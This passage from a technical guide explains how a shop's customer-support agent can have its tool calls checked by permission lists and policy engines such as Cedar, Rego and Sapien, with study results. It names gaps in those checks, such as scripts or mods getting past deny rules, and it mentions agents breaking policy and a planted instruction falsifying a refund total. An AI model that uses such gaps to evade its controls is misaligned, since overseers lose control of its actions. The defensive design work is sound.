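Some rules are too vague for software to enforce reliably until their author explains what they mean, as Sharma (2026) points out in *ContextCov*, which describes a system that automatically turns instruction files into checks. If the shop's management wrote "be careful with suspicious refunds", an engineer could turn it into "a manager approves a customer's fourth refund in 30 days". The engine can count refunds, but the numbers four and 30 are new policy, and management should choose them. The new rule would delay a customer who received four faulty items and miss a fraudster's first claim.

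For the airline's compensation rule, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's response is exactly "compensation". The shop could do something similar for R6 if it first moved compensation into a separate tool, so the engine could distinguish it from a refund. The table compares that version with two alternatives.

| Checkable version of R6 | Legitimate payments it holds up | Violations it misses |
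|---|---|---|
| The customer must send the exact word "compensation" | The customer asks in other words | The agent makes an offer and tells the customer what to type |
| The customer must submit a claim form | The customer asks in the chat but doesn't use the form | The agent suggests a claim that the customer had not considered |
| A manager must approve every payment | All of them, until a manager answers | The manager approves without checking who raised the subject |

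The form is probably the best of these for the shop. It gives the engine a definite record that the model can't create, and a permanent link in the chat would let customers find the form without the agent offering it. None of the versions covers promises the agent makes in a reply, so the shop still needs the prose rule.

A rewritten rule can also be stricter than the original. For example, the airline agent is supposed to collect the user's details before the trip details. Hong and colleagues suggest dividing the booking between sub-agents that work in a fixed order. Code can then enforce the order, but the airline has to redesign its agent, and a customer who starts with the destination may have to repeat it later.

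Such differences can arise even when people review the translation carefully. *LEANGUARD* (2026) formalizes the parts of three customer-service policies that tool checks can enforce. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, yet two of the 45 were stricter than the original text. The evaluation separately counts the calls that those two rules blocked. The shop could do the same by labelling each check that departs from its written rule, so that nobody mistakes a refusal caused by the rewrite for a violation of the original.

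## Permission lists: allow, ask and deny patterns

A permission list lets a builder enforce rules without programming. Claude Code has one, and Anthropic's kit for building agents applies the same deny and ask rules, so a support agent built with the kit could use one too.

Suppose the shop's engineers use Claude Code to maintain its refund software and have connected Claude Code to a test copy of the four shop tools.

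### How a pattern matches a call

A rule is a tool's name, sometimes followed by a specifier in parentheses that narrows it. `Bash` covers every shell command, while `Bash(git push *)` covers commands that start with `git push`. The asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. Anthropic advises putting it after the subcommand, because `Bash(git log *)` allows only `git log` commands, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command.

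In Claude Code, a deny rule that contains only a tool's name removes that tool from the model's context. If the rule also has a specifier, the tool stays available and Claude Code blocks only the matching calls. Removal is better for a tool the agent never needs, because the model wastes no turns on calls that will fail.

Rules about files combine `Read` or `Edit` with a path. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the first characters determine where the path starts:

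- `//` starts at the root of the file system.
- `~/` starts at the user's home directory.
- `/` starts at a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule.
- `./`, or no prefix, starts at the current directory.

The single slash is easy to misread. In a personal settings file, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects `~/.claude/secrets`, not the project's `secrets` folder. Claude Code also accepts `Grep(secrets/**)` as a deny rule but never checks searches against it. The working version is `Read(secrets/**)`.

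When a call is ambiguous, Claude Code generally reads deny rules broadly and allow rules narrowly:

| Situation | An allow rule takes effect if | A deny rule takes effect if |
|---|---|---|
| One line joins several commands | Every part is allowed or read-only | Any part matches |
| The command first sets a variable | The variable is on a short list of safe ones | The rest of the command matches |
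| The pattern is `secrets/**` | The folder is directly under the current directory | A folder of that name is anywhere below it |
| The path goes through a symbolic link, a file that points to another | Both the link and its target match | Either one matches |

A link inside an allowed folder therefore can't expose a private key that the engineer has denied elsewhere.

### Five calls against eight rules

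The engineers' list has eight rules. The settings file stores them as three JSON arrays, and the numbers are only for reference.

```
deny    1  WebSearch
        2  Read(.env)
        3  Bash(aws *)
ask     4  Bash(git push *)
        5  mcp__shop__issue_refund
allow   6  Bash(npm test *)
        7  Bash(aws s3 ls)
        8  mcp__shop__*
```

The `.env` file holds passwords, and `aws` controls the shop's account with Amazon's cloud service. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, regardless of how specific each rule is.

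| Proposed call | Matching rules | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws s3 ls` | 3, 7 | 3 | Block |
| `npm test && git push origin main` | 6 for the first part, 4 for the second | 4 | Ask |
| Read `config/current`, a link to `.env` | 2 | 2 | Block |
| `issue_refund` for $9 | 5, 8 | 5 | Ask |
| `npm install express` | None | None | Depends on the permission mode |

The first call only lists stored files, and rule 7 allows that exact command, but the broad deny in rule 3 still blocks it. Moving rule 3 to the ask group wouldn't help much, because the listing would then need approval every time. The engineers could instead delete rule 3 and run Claude Code in its Manual mode. Rule 7 would then let the listing through, and a person would have to approve any `aws` command that could change something.

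A deny rule for file paths can have an exception, which also goes in the deny group. `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exception must come after the rule it modifies and works only on rules from the same settings file, so an engineer can't use it to cancel the organisation's deny rule.

The last call matches no pattern, so the outcome depends on the mode. Claude Code asks the user in manual mode, refuses the call in "don't ask" mode, and has a second model review it in auto mode. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), ordinary interactive sessions have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283. By default, then, a model decides many of the calls that the engineers' list doesn't cover.

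### How other systems choose between rules

Codex uses rules to decide which commands may run outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally runs them. This rule, in the format of OpenAI's *Rules*, allows the storage listing:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["aws", "s3", "ls"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["aws s3 ls"],
    not_match = ["aws s3 rm"],
)
```

Codex splits the command into a list of arguments and compares the start of that list with the pattern. The last two fields hold test examples, and when Codex loads the file, it checks that the rule matches the first and not the second. A Claude Code rule is a single string that can't include tests, so an engineer has to test it separately.

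If several Codex rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest decision, with forbidden overriding prompt and prompt overriding allow. Codex also splits simple chains of commands and checks each part, but it doesn't split scripts that use features such as variables or redirection. A rule for one command inside such a script therefore won't match. OpenAI still labels the rules experimental.

Gemini CLI gives every rule a priority, and when rules conflict, the one with the highest priority applies. In Google's *Policy engine*, a rule's source sets its base priority: 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 3 for workspaces, 4 for users and 5 for administrators. A high-priority allow rule can therefore make an exception to a lower-priority deny rule, which Claude Code's rule order prevents. But nobody can tell what a deny rule does without checking the priorities of the other rules. Google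 has warned that the workspace level doesn't work, so a deny rule saved there has no effect.

The same two rules, a deny for `aws *` and an allow for `aws s3 ls`, can thus have different results:

| Method | What decides | Result for `aws s3 ls` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Block |
| Codex | The strictest decision | Block |
| Gemini CLI | The highest priority | Depends on the numbers |
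| First match, common in firewalls | The rule nearest the top of the list | Block if the deny comes first, run if the allow does |
| Most specific match | The narrowest pattern | Run |

Even when deny rules come first, allow and ask rules can conflict. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order for its agent as deny, allow, ask. Under that order, rule 8 in the engineers' list would let every refund run before the agent reached rule 5.

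The method for resolving conflicts between rules can differ even within one product. Soldani notes that the more specific path takes precedence in the read settings of Claude Code's sandbox. An engineer can block reads of the home directory there and allow them for one project folder inside it, but the same pair written as permission rules would leave the project folder blocked.

### Rules from several settings files

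Claude Code reads settings from five levels. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the organisation's managed settings highest, then the command line, a person's own file for one project, the project team's shared file, and a person's file for all projects. For most settings, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that specifies one.

For permission rules, Anthropic's software instead combines the rules from all five levels and checks the combined set in the usual order. If an engineer denies `git push` in a personal file, the deny holds even when a project's higher-ranking shared file allows it.

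Lower-level settings can't override a managed rule, but engineers can still allow anything the organisation hasn't restricted. They often do so without editing a settings file, because choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a new allow rule. An organisation that wants a fixed list can turn on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from the other settings files.

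A shared project file arrives with the repository, so a stranger may have written it. Claude Code therefore applies the file's allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder, in a dialog that lists those rules. It applies deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent.

Deny-first order has one important exception. A mod, which is an add-on whose code runs inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block if the computer has no managed settings and the user is not signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan. Soldani advises treating any installed mod as part of the permission system.

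### The shop's six rules as patterns

The engineers' list protects their own work. Writing the support agent's six rules as patterns is much harder:

| Rule | Closest pattern | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R1: own orders only | None | The call doesn't show who owns the order |
| R2: manager above $200 | Ask for `issue_refund` | Every refund waits |
| R3: $500 a day | None | The list has no memory of earlier refunds |
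| R4: identity check first | None | The list has no memory of the check |
| R5: customer data only to its owner | Ask for `send_email` | Every email waits, and someone has to check whose data it contains |
| R6: compensation only on request | Ask for a separate compensation tool | Every payment waits, and the agent can still promise one in a reply |

Argument patterns can't enforce R2, because a settings file can't match the arguments of the shop's MCP tools. Claude Code skips rules that contain such patterns, although it reports this when an interactive session starts. A deny rule on the command line can match an MCP argument, but only as text, so the pattern `amount_usd:2*` would block refunds of $2, $20 and $240 and let $300 through. Claude Code also never matches an argument that the model leaves out, so if the refund tool treated a missing amount as a full refund, the pattern wouldn't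 block it. Even a pattern that matched the right amounts would refuse the refund instead of sending it to a manager.

R5 has to block every address except the current customer's, but a deny pattern can only name addresses to block. An allow rule can't approve a call by matching the recipient's address either. Anthropic's reason is that one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. For example, an email could have the right recipient but contain somebody else's order.

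### Where a list is enough

A list can still help the support agent, which needs only its four shop tools. If the agent runs on Anthropic's kit, bare deny rules can remove the shell, the file tools and web access. To refuse everything else by default, the shop has to allow the four tools and select "don't ask" mode. A deny rule for `*` followed by four allow rules would remove the shop tools too. Soldani notes that "don't ask" mode still permits file reads inside the working directory, so the file-reading tool needs its own deny rule.

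Lists also suit rules about fixed commands, such as the ban on `rails credentials` that Yan counted as fully covered. The check is fast because it doesn't use a model, and the same rules always give the same result for the same call. Claude Code's `/permissions` command shows each rule with the file it came from, so an engineer can trace an unexpected refusal to one line.

A deny rule protects a fixed path well as long as the agent uses the expected tools. In Claude Code, a deny rule for `.env` covers the file tools, recognised shell commands such as `cat`, and redirections that name the file, but not a script that opens the file itself.

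Command patterns have a similar gap, because a program can often be started in more than one way. UT Austin's lecture slides treat deny patterns as protection against accidents. The instructor's list has about 20 deny patterns for classic disasters, such as erasing a disk, and allows every other shell command. He relies on repository backups and on reviewing the agent's changes. He tells students not to start with a list this permissive, and to add allow rules one at a time, when a prompt becomes annoying and they can explain why skipping it is safe.

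### Does writing more patterns help?

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested how far extra patterns can improve a list, starting from 170 rules for shells, cloud services, containers and databases. These rules gave the right verdict (allow, warn, block or send for review) for about 95% of the actions in two earlier collections, but for only 48% of 189 new actions that Yang assembled independently of the rules.

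Yang then wrote another set of rules by hand for cloud services, automated build pipelines and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Yang used separate examples of the same kinds of threat while writing them. Accuracy on the 189 actions rose to 56%, with large differences between the eight categories:

| Category | Original rules | With the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that persist in a shell | 73% | 77% |
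| File-system configuration | 50% | 58% |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52% | 65% |
| Cloud identities and secrets | 40% | 70% |
| Build pipelines and infrastructure | 36% | 48% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% |
| Monitoring | 59% | 59% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% |

The overall score understates the benefit. The rules let through 33% of dangerous actions with at most a warning, down from 53%, and still flagged 22% of harmless actions.

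Yang attributes the remaining errors to harmful and harmless actions that look the same. An engineer fixing a fault and an intruder stealing passwords can both type `kubectl get secret`, and no pattern can allow one and block the other. Yang proposes a rival method, in which a language model judges the actions that rules can't decide. Three of the models tested scored 84% to 85% on the new actions when used without rules. On the larger of the two earlier collections, however, the rules scored higher than every model.

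The argument about identical commands is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused most of the errors. The added rules covered cloud services and build pipelines, so the unchanged scores for databases and software packages aren't surprising. Yang also says that categories where intent matters didn't improve at all, but the paper's table puts network traffic and build pipelines among them, and both gained at least 12 points. With about 24 actions per category, a few cases can shift a score considerably. The best model also judged 86% of the database actions correctly. It couldn't have separated identical calls from their text alone, so many of the database actions must have differed in their wording or in the context available to the model.

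At the shop, too, the call to refund $40 for order A-1042 is identical whether or not the order belongs to the verified customer. Yang's pattern rules examined only an action's content and parameters, so they would have treated both refunds alike. A program can tell them apart without a language model if it can look up the order's owner and the verified customer and compare the two.

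## Structured policies for a single tool call

To compare an order's owner with the verified customer, an engine needs two facts that aren't in the tool call. A structured policy gives the shop a place to supply them, because the engine computes each decision from five inputs:

```
decision = f(caller, tool, arguments, context, policy)
```

For a refund, the caller is the verified customer, and the arguments are the order number and the amount. The context holds facts that the shop's own software adds, such as a manager's approval. If the engine uses nothing else, the same inputs always give the same decision, so an engineer can take a disputed refusal from the log and reproduce it.

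Systems differ in the decisions they can return. The policy language Cedar has only allow and deny. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) adds a third, asking a person. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses four: allow, deny, require approval, and transform, which can remove a secret from a tool's output.

### What the schema fixes

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, developed the open-source language Cedar and uses it in Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. AgentCore's gateway sits between an agent and its tools. According to AWS, once the shop attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call the policy doesn't permit.

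A Cedar request asks whether a principal may take an action on a resource in a given context. For the shop, the principal is the customer, the action is `issue_refund`, and the resource is the order. A schema declares these types and their fields:

```
entity Customer;
entity Order { owner?: Customer };

action issue_refund appliesTo {
  principal: Customer,
  resource: Order,
  context: {
    call_id: String,
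    amount_usd: Long,
    approval?: { role: String, call_id: String }
  }
};
```

The question marks make the owner and the approval optional, since a guest's order has no owner and most refunds have no approval. `Long` is Cedar's whole-number type.

According to *AutoCedar* (2026), Cedar's validator checks each policy against the schema while someone is writing the policy. The validator would reject a policy that misspelled `amount_usd` or compared it with a string.

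AgentCore generates the schema from the tools' descriptions. It converts integer arguments to `Long` and other numbers to `Decimal`, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. Cedar compares decimals with functions such as `greaterThan` instead of operators such as `>`, so a real shop might prefer to express amounts in whole cents. The examples here use whole dollars.

### R1 and R2 in Cedar

```
// refunds
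permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
);

// R1
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless { resource has owner && resource.owner == principal };

// R2
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount_usd > 200 }
unless {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.role == "manager" &&
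  context.approval.call_id == context.call_id
};
```

The part in parentheses is the policy's scope, and the `when` and `unless` clauses are its conditions. A request satisfies a policy if it matches the scope, every `when` clause is true and every `unless` clause is false. Cedar evaluates all the policies and combines the results in three steps:

1. If the request satisfies any forbid policy, the decision is Deny.
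2. Otherwise, if it satisfies any permit policy, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

The third step is default deny. AWS proved with automated reasoning that the order of the policies in the file makes no difference.

Suppose the verified customer owns order A-1060, worth $250, while order A-2210 belongs to somebody else. The model proposes three refunds:

| | $150 on A-1060 | $150 on A-2210 | $250 on A-1060, no approval |
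|---|---|---|---|
| `refunds` (permit) | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| R1 (forbid) | Not satisfied: the customer is the owner | Satisfied: the customer is not the owner | Not satisfied: the customer is the owner |
| R2 (forbid) | Not satisfied: 150 is not above 200 | Not satisfied: 150 is not above 200 | Satisfied: 250 is above 200 and there is no approval |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |
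| Policy behind the decision | `refunds` | R1 | R2 |

Cedar returns the last row along with the decision, so the shop's software can tell the model why a call failed. This is one reason to write R1 as a forbid. If the shop had put the ownership test inside the permit instead, the second refund would still have failed, but under step 3, where Cedar has no policy to name.

A forbid also still applies after someone adds a new permit. If an engineer adds a permit that lets long-standing customers use every tool, an ownership test inside the old permit no longer protects other people's orders, but R1 still does because no permit can override it. AWS recommends forbid policies for this purpose even though requests are denied by default. For emergencies, AWS's *Common policy patterns* suggests an unconditional forbid, which stops every tool at once.

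### When a fact is missing

The `has` tests in R1 and R2 matter because Cedar skips any policy that produces an error. Without the test in R2, Cedar would hit an error trying to read the role of an approval that doesn't exist. It would then skip R2, leaving only the permit, and the $250 refund would go through.

Cedar's documentation justifies skipping policies that produce errors with the example of an application that works well with 100 policies. If any error meant refusal, adding a faulty 101st policy could block every request. The drawback is that skipping a faulty forbid policy removes a prohibition, so the layer fails open. Skipping a faulty permit policy can only take a permission away.

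The shop has two protections. The schema marks the approval as optional, so the validator rejects any policy that reads the approval without checking that it exists. Cedar also reports errors along with its decision, so the shop's software can refuse any refund whose evaluation produced an error.

### Approval in a language without "ask"

Cedar can't return "ask", but the shop's software can use a second evaluation to determine when to ask. When Cedar denies the $250 refund, the software resubmits the request with a hypothetical approval from a manager in the context. If Cedar now returns Allow, only the approval is missing, so the software holds the call and sends it to a manager. If Cedar still returns Deny, the software refuses the call.

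A $250 refund on somebody else's order fails both times because of R1. Once a manager approves a legitimate refund, the software adds the real approval record, with the held call's identifier, and submits the call a third time.

The software could instead check whether R2 was the only policy that caused the denial. That is simpler, but an engineer would have to update the software whenever the shop added another rule that a manager can waive.

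### Supplying the facts in AgentCore

These policies need some changes before they can run on AgentCore. The resource there is always the gateway, not an order, and a policy can't define new kinds of entity. It sees the tool's arguments, the current time and the caller's identity token. R1 would look roughly like this:

```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
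  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
unless {
  context.input has order_owner &&
  context.input.order_owner == principal.id
};
```

The comparison works only if the token identifies the customer. If the agent signs in under its own name, every customer has the same `principal.id`.

The order's owner is now one of the tool's arguments, so the shop can't trust the model's value for it. AgentCore can run a function called an interceptor before it evaluates the policy, and HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes using it to add facts to the request. The shop's interceptor could look up the order and overwrite the model's value for `order_owner`. It could add the approval record in the same way.

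### Cedar, Rego, Progent and ToolGuardian

R2 compares a field with a constant, whereas R1 compares two fields, which the simplest policy languages can't do. *Brain API* (2026) tested how many of Cedar's published example policies, which cover matters such as document sharing, could be written in a language that only allows comparisons with constants. The language could express less than a quarter of them. The main obstacle was comparisons between two entities, which accounted for 24 of 35 statements.

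Cedar allows such comparisons but has no loops and can't call outside services. These limits let a solver check a policy against every possible request instead of a sample. In June 2025, AWS released open-source tools for this analysis, including a compiler verified in the proof language Lean, according to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes checks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A newer AWS service, Greenlight, flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

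No such analysis can show whether a policy matches what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds must be "$500 or less", but the code tests for an amount below 500. The policy is consistent, but it wrongly denies a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar also evaluates each request on its own, so it isn't enough for R3 and R4. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* introduces Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions on earlier calls, but InfoQ (2026) reports that using those conditions means losing Cedar's automated analysis.

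**Rego** is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. A Rego policy can return any value, including "ask":

```rego
package shop

default decision := "deny"

own_order if input.order.owner == input.customer

approved if {
    input.approval.role == "manager"
    input.approval.call_id == input.call_id
}

needs_manager if {
    input.amount_usd > 200
    not approved
}

decision := "ask" if {
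    own_order
    needs_manager
}

decision := "allow" if {
    own_order
    not needs_manager
}
```

Rego has no built-in rule that prohibitions override permissions, so the policy author has to write the default and specify how rules combine. Missing facts can cause trouble too. If the call has no amount, Rego can't establish that the refund needs a manager, so the last rule allows it. Rego policies can search lists and fetch data over the network, which makes them more flexible than Cedar policies but harder to analyse across all possible requests.

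**Progent**, a 2025 system by Shi, He and colleagues, is closer to a typed permission list. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments and can specify what happens after a refusal, such as sending the model a message or asking the user a question. R2's limit is easy to write as a rule. The rules don't consult the shop's database, so for R1, after each identity check, the software could generate a new rule listing the customer's own order numbers.

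**ToolGuardian** uses logic programs, in which a solver derives conclusions from facts and rules. In this style, R1 and R2 take two lines:

```
deny(C, r1) :- refund(C, Order), customer(C, P), not owner(Order, P).
deny(C, r2) :- refund(C, _), amount(C, A), A > 200, not approved(C).
```

Here `C` is the call, and `not` means that the solver can't derive the fact. The policy therefore denies a call for an order without a recorded owner. But if the `customer` fact is missing, the first rule never applies, so the shop would need another rule for calls without a verified customer.

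In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote the same policy as a logic program, as ordinary Python code and as instructions for a language model. All three versions gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that each version matched its specification. When they removed the Python version's rules about combinations of calls, it still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but only four of the eight that involved several steps.

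Ordinary code can enforce a policy on a single call as well as a logic program can. Ravindran and Deochake found that the solver took negligible time to run. Choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules and their exceptions, and checking the results took more work. They also stress that a deterministic policy can be consistently wrong.

| | What it can express | What an engineer can analyse | Main work for the author |
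|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Comparisons among caller, resource, arguments and context | All possible requests, with a solver | The schema and a supply of reliable facts |
| Rego | Almost any computation, with any result | Mostly individual test cases | The default, the combining rule and missing data |
| Progent | Conditions on a tool's arguments | Types and overlapping conditions | Generating rules for facts outside the call |
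| ToolGuardian | Chains of rules, including combinations of calls | Which rules led to a decision | The vocabulary and the exceptions |

Cedar is probably the best fit for R1 and R2, because the rules are short and the shop can check in advance what a change would allow. A company that already uses Open Policy Agent has a good reason to stay with Rego. Two refund rules can also go in the refund tool's own code, but then the shop must release new software whenever management changes the limit.

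### Policies from several sources

So far the shop's management has written every rule. In practice, some rules come from the software's developers, some from the company and some from the person who starts a particular run. A layered policy combines the rules from these sources and ranks the sources in a fixed order of authority.

Agentao is software for running agents inside another application, which its authors call the host. It decides each call in this order:

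1. Deny the call if it fails a built-in safety check.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it matches a restriction set for this run.
4. Otherwise, apply the first matching rule from the user or host.
5. If there is none, apply the first matching rule of the current mode.
6. If there is none, ask for confirmation if the tool requires it, and otherwise allow the call.

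Suppose the shop runs its agent this way, with a rule that allows refunds up to $200. The mode it has chosen includes a rule against all payments. That rule is only a general default, and the shop's own rule should override it. One afternoon, new staff practise with the agent on live accounts, and their supervisor bans all refunds for that run. This ban should override the shop's rule. The table shows what happens to a $150 refund:

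| Conflict | Intended result | Agentao | Flat list, deny wins | Flat list, most specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode denies payments, shop allows refunds up to $200 | Run | Run | **Block** | Run |
| Supervisor denies refunds, shop allows refunds up to $200 | Block | Block | Block | **Run** |

Each flat list resolves one of the two conflicts incorrectly. Both conflicts are between a broad deny and a narrower allow, so a list that doesn't record who wrote each rule can't treat the two conflicts differently. A first-match list would give the right results if everyone inserted rules in order of authority. Agentao keeps rules from different sources separate, so people don't have to maintain that order themselves.

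Cedar can also produce both results. The shop would express the mode's default by not writing a permit for payments, so a permit added later could allow them. It would write the supervisor's ban as a forbid, which no permit can override.

The order of the host's rules still matters in Agentao. If the rule allowing refunds up to $200 comes before R1, the agent can refund $150 on another customer's order. The last step also departs from default deny, because a new tool with neither a rule nor a confirmation setting may run unchecked. Jin and colleagues say the system offers no formal safety guarantees.

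### What happened when code enforced the rules

Hong and colleagues tested agents with and without coded checks on the airline, in-car and medical benchmarks whose requirements they had analysed. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and another language model simulated the user. The agent's prompt always contained the full policy, so the experiment compared a written policy alone with a written policy plus coded checks.

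In the runs without enforcement, the checks recorded the calls they would have rejected but let them through. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one such call and the share of tasks the agent completed on the first try. The p-value is the probability of a difference in completion rate at least this large if the checks had no effect.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no enforcement | Completed, no enforcement | Completed, with enforcement | p-value |
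|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline), GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-bench (airline), GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench (in-car), GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench (medical), GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | Below 0.01 |

With enforcement, the violation rate was 0% in every test, including 50 medical tasks in which the simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. On those tasks, 62% of runs contained a violation when the policies were not enforced.

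These rates are zero by construction, because a call counted as a violation only if the checks would reject it, and enforcement blocked every such call. The rate would have been zero even if a check had contained a mistake. For example, the airline's cancellation tool takes a `user_id` from the model and compares it with the ticket owner's ID. If the model supplies the owner's ID, the call passes even when someone else is in the chat.

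The violation rates measured without enforcement are less exact than they look. Some checks needed an argument that the original tool didn't have, so the researchers paused the agent and asked it to repeat the call with the extra argument. They counted the run as a violation if the agent couldn't supply the argument, and as unknown if it wouldn't repeat the call. On the airline tasks, 10% of GPT-5's runs were unknown, so its true violation rate could be as high as 30%.

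Task completion didn't fall in any comparison. The in-car and medical gains in the table are statistically significant, but the airline gains are not. There were only 50 airline tasks, so GPT-5's improvement amounts to one extra task. In another version of the medical test, the agent had two general tools for web requests instead of eight specific ones. It completed 64% of the tasks, three points less than with the checked tools, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.27).

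Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a rejected call returns an error with the reason, and the agent can then try something else. Sigdel and Baral instead replayed recorded sequences of tool calls, with no language model involved, and altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid. The strictest policy blocked 68% of the altered calls, but task success fell from 36% to 7%. The policy wrongly blocked only about 7% of legitimate calls, so false blocks probably don't account for most of the fall. The result is consistent with Hong and colleagues' explanation, because a fixed script can't use the error to choose a better call.

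Their experiment also compared kinds of policy. Rules that allow or deny whole tools blocked none of the altered calls, while limits on arguments and budgets blocked 60%. Checking argument types also blocked none, even though the planned alterations included wrong types, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

Neither study shows how often a newer model would break the shop's rules. GPT-5's violation rate was less than half of GPT-4o's on the same airline tasks with the same instructions, and a later model may differ just as much. The shop can measure how often its own agent breaks the rules by using R1 and R2 in dry-run mode and counting the refunds they would have stopped.

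## Policies that depend on earlier steps

Suppose a customer returns items from three different orders on the same day, and the agent proposes a $190 refund for each. R2 permits all three, but the third breaks R3:

| Refund | Already refunded today | Total with this refund | R2: above $200 needs a manager | R3: at most $500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $190 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
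| Second | $190 | $380 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Third | $380 | $570 | Satisfied | Broken |

The three calls differ only in their order numbers, so checking one call at a time can't single out the third. Enforcing the shop's rules requires keeping a counter for R3, the order of events for R4, and provenance for R5, meaning a record of which earlier inputs and results a piece of data came from.

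### A running total for R3

Cedar remembers nothing between requests, but the shop's payment database already lists every refund. Before asking Cedar for a decision, the shop's software can add up the customer's refunds for the day and put the sum in the context. R3 is then an ordinary policy for a single call:

```
// R3
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.refunded_today_usd + context.amount_usd > 500 };
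```

For the third refund, Cedar computes 380 + 190 = 570 and denies the call. The same method fixes the gap in R2 that let a customer collect $240 as two $120 refunds. If the software also supplies the amount already refunded on the order, R2 can compare the combined amount with $200, and the second refund request has to go to a manager.

The total has to come from the payment database, not the history of the current chat. Otherwise, a customer could collect $500 in a morning chat and another $500 in the afternoon.

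Like the customer's identity, the refund total can't come from the model. If compaction removed the first refund from a long chat, the model might report a total that is too low, and a planted instruction could make it write 0. The runtime in *LEANGUARD*, which checks calls against policies written in the proof language Lean, avoids this by treating the whole proposed call as untrusted. The surrounding software reads the current state from the backend and derives the facts itself, so a note claiming that the customer has already approved something has no effect.

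Even a correct total can miss refunds that the model proposes at the same time. *LEANGUARD* records a reservation for each allowed call before the tool runs, which stops the agent from repeating a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown. The shop could likewise count the $190 towards the day's total as soon as it allows the refund, and release the amount only if the payment service confirms that the payment failed. The check and the reservation must happen in one indivisible database operation, because the customer may have two chats open.

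When a limit blocks a call, software can sometimes find a version that the limit allows. In one of *LEANGUARD*'s examples, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70. A search changes the amount to 40 and proves that the policy permits it. Of 252 recorded calls that had failed because of their argument values, the search found a permitted change for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The runtime doesn't yet use the search on live calls. For the shop's third refund, the search would suggest $120. That satisfies R3 but leaves the customer $70 short, so management would have to decide whether partial refunds are acceptable.

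### The order of calls for R4

An engine that has no memory can also enforce R4. When `verify_customer` succeeds, the shop's software stores the result for that chat and includes it in the context of every later request. A Cedar policy can then forbid refunds unless the context includes that result.

Rules about timing need more than a yes or no. *LEANGUARD* has three operators for them, each of which can apply to a limited period and to a particular customer, conversation or resource:

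- **Once** requires that an event happened earlier. This is enough for R4.
- **Previous** requires that a condition held at the last relevant event, such as the last time the agent read this order.
- **Since** requires that a condition has held continuously after some event. The shop could use it to require that nobody has changed the account's email address since the identity check.

A longer procedure would need many such conditions, so it may be easier to write the whole procedure as one pattern. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine that works this way. When the agent proposes a call, Sapien adds it to the history of completed calls and checks whether the extended history is a valid prefix, meaning the beginning of at least one sequence the policy permits. If it isn't, Sapien denies the call.

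The patterns are regular expressions, a notation that programmers normally use to search text, with tool calls in place of characters. A dot means "then", an asterisk means "any number of times", a plus sign after an expression means "at least once", and two vertical bars let the steps of two procedures mix in any order. In this style, R4 looks like this:

```
lookup_orders* || send_email* ||
( (verify_customer@checks)+ .
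  issue_refund(order_id=PREDICATE(identity_ok))* )

def identity_ok(order_id):
    return checks[-1].result["verified"]
```

The agent can look up orders and send emails at any time, but refunds come only after at least one identity check. `@checks` stores each identity check with its arguments and result. The function `identity_ok` then reads the latest result, because a failed check is also a completed call. In a chat where the customer first gives the wrong postcode, Sapien would decide as follows:

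| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | Deny | No permitted sequence has a refund before an identity check |
| `verify_customer`, wrong postcode | Allow | An identity check can come first |
| `issue_refund` | Deny | The latest check failed |
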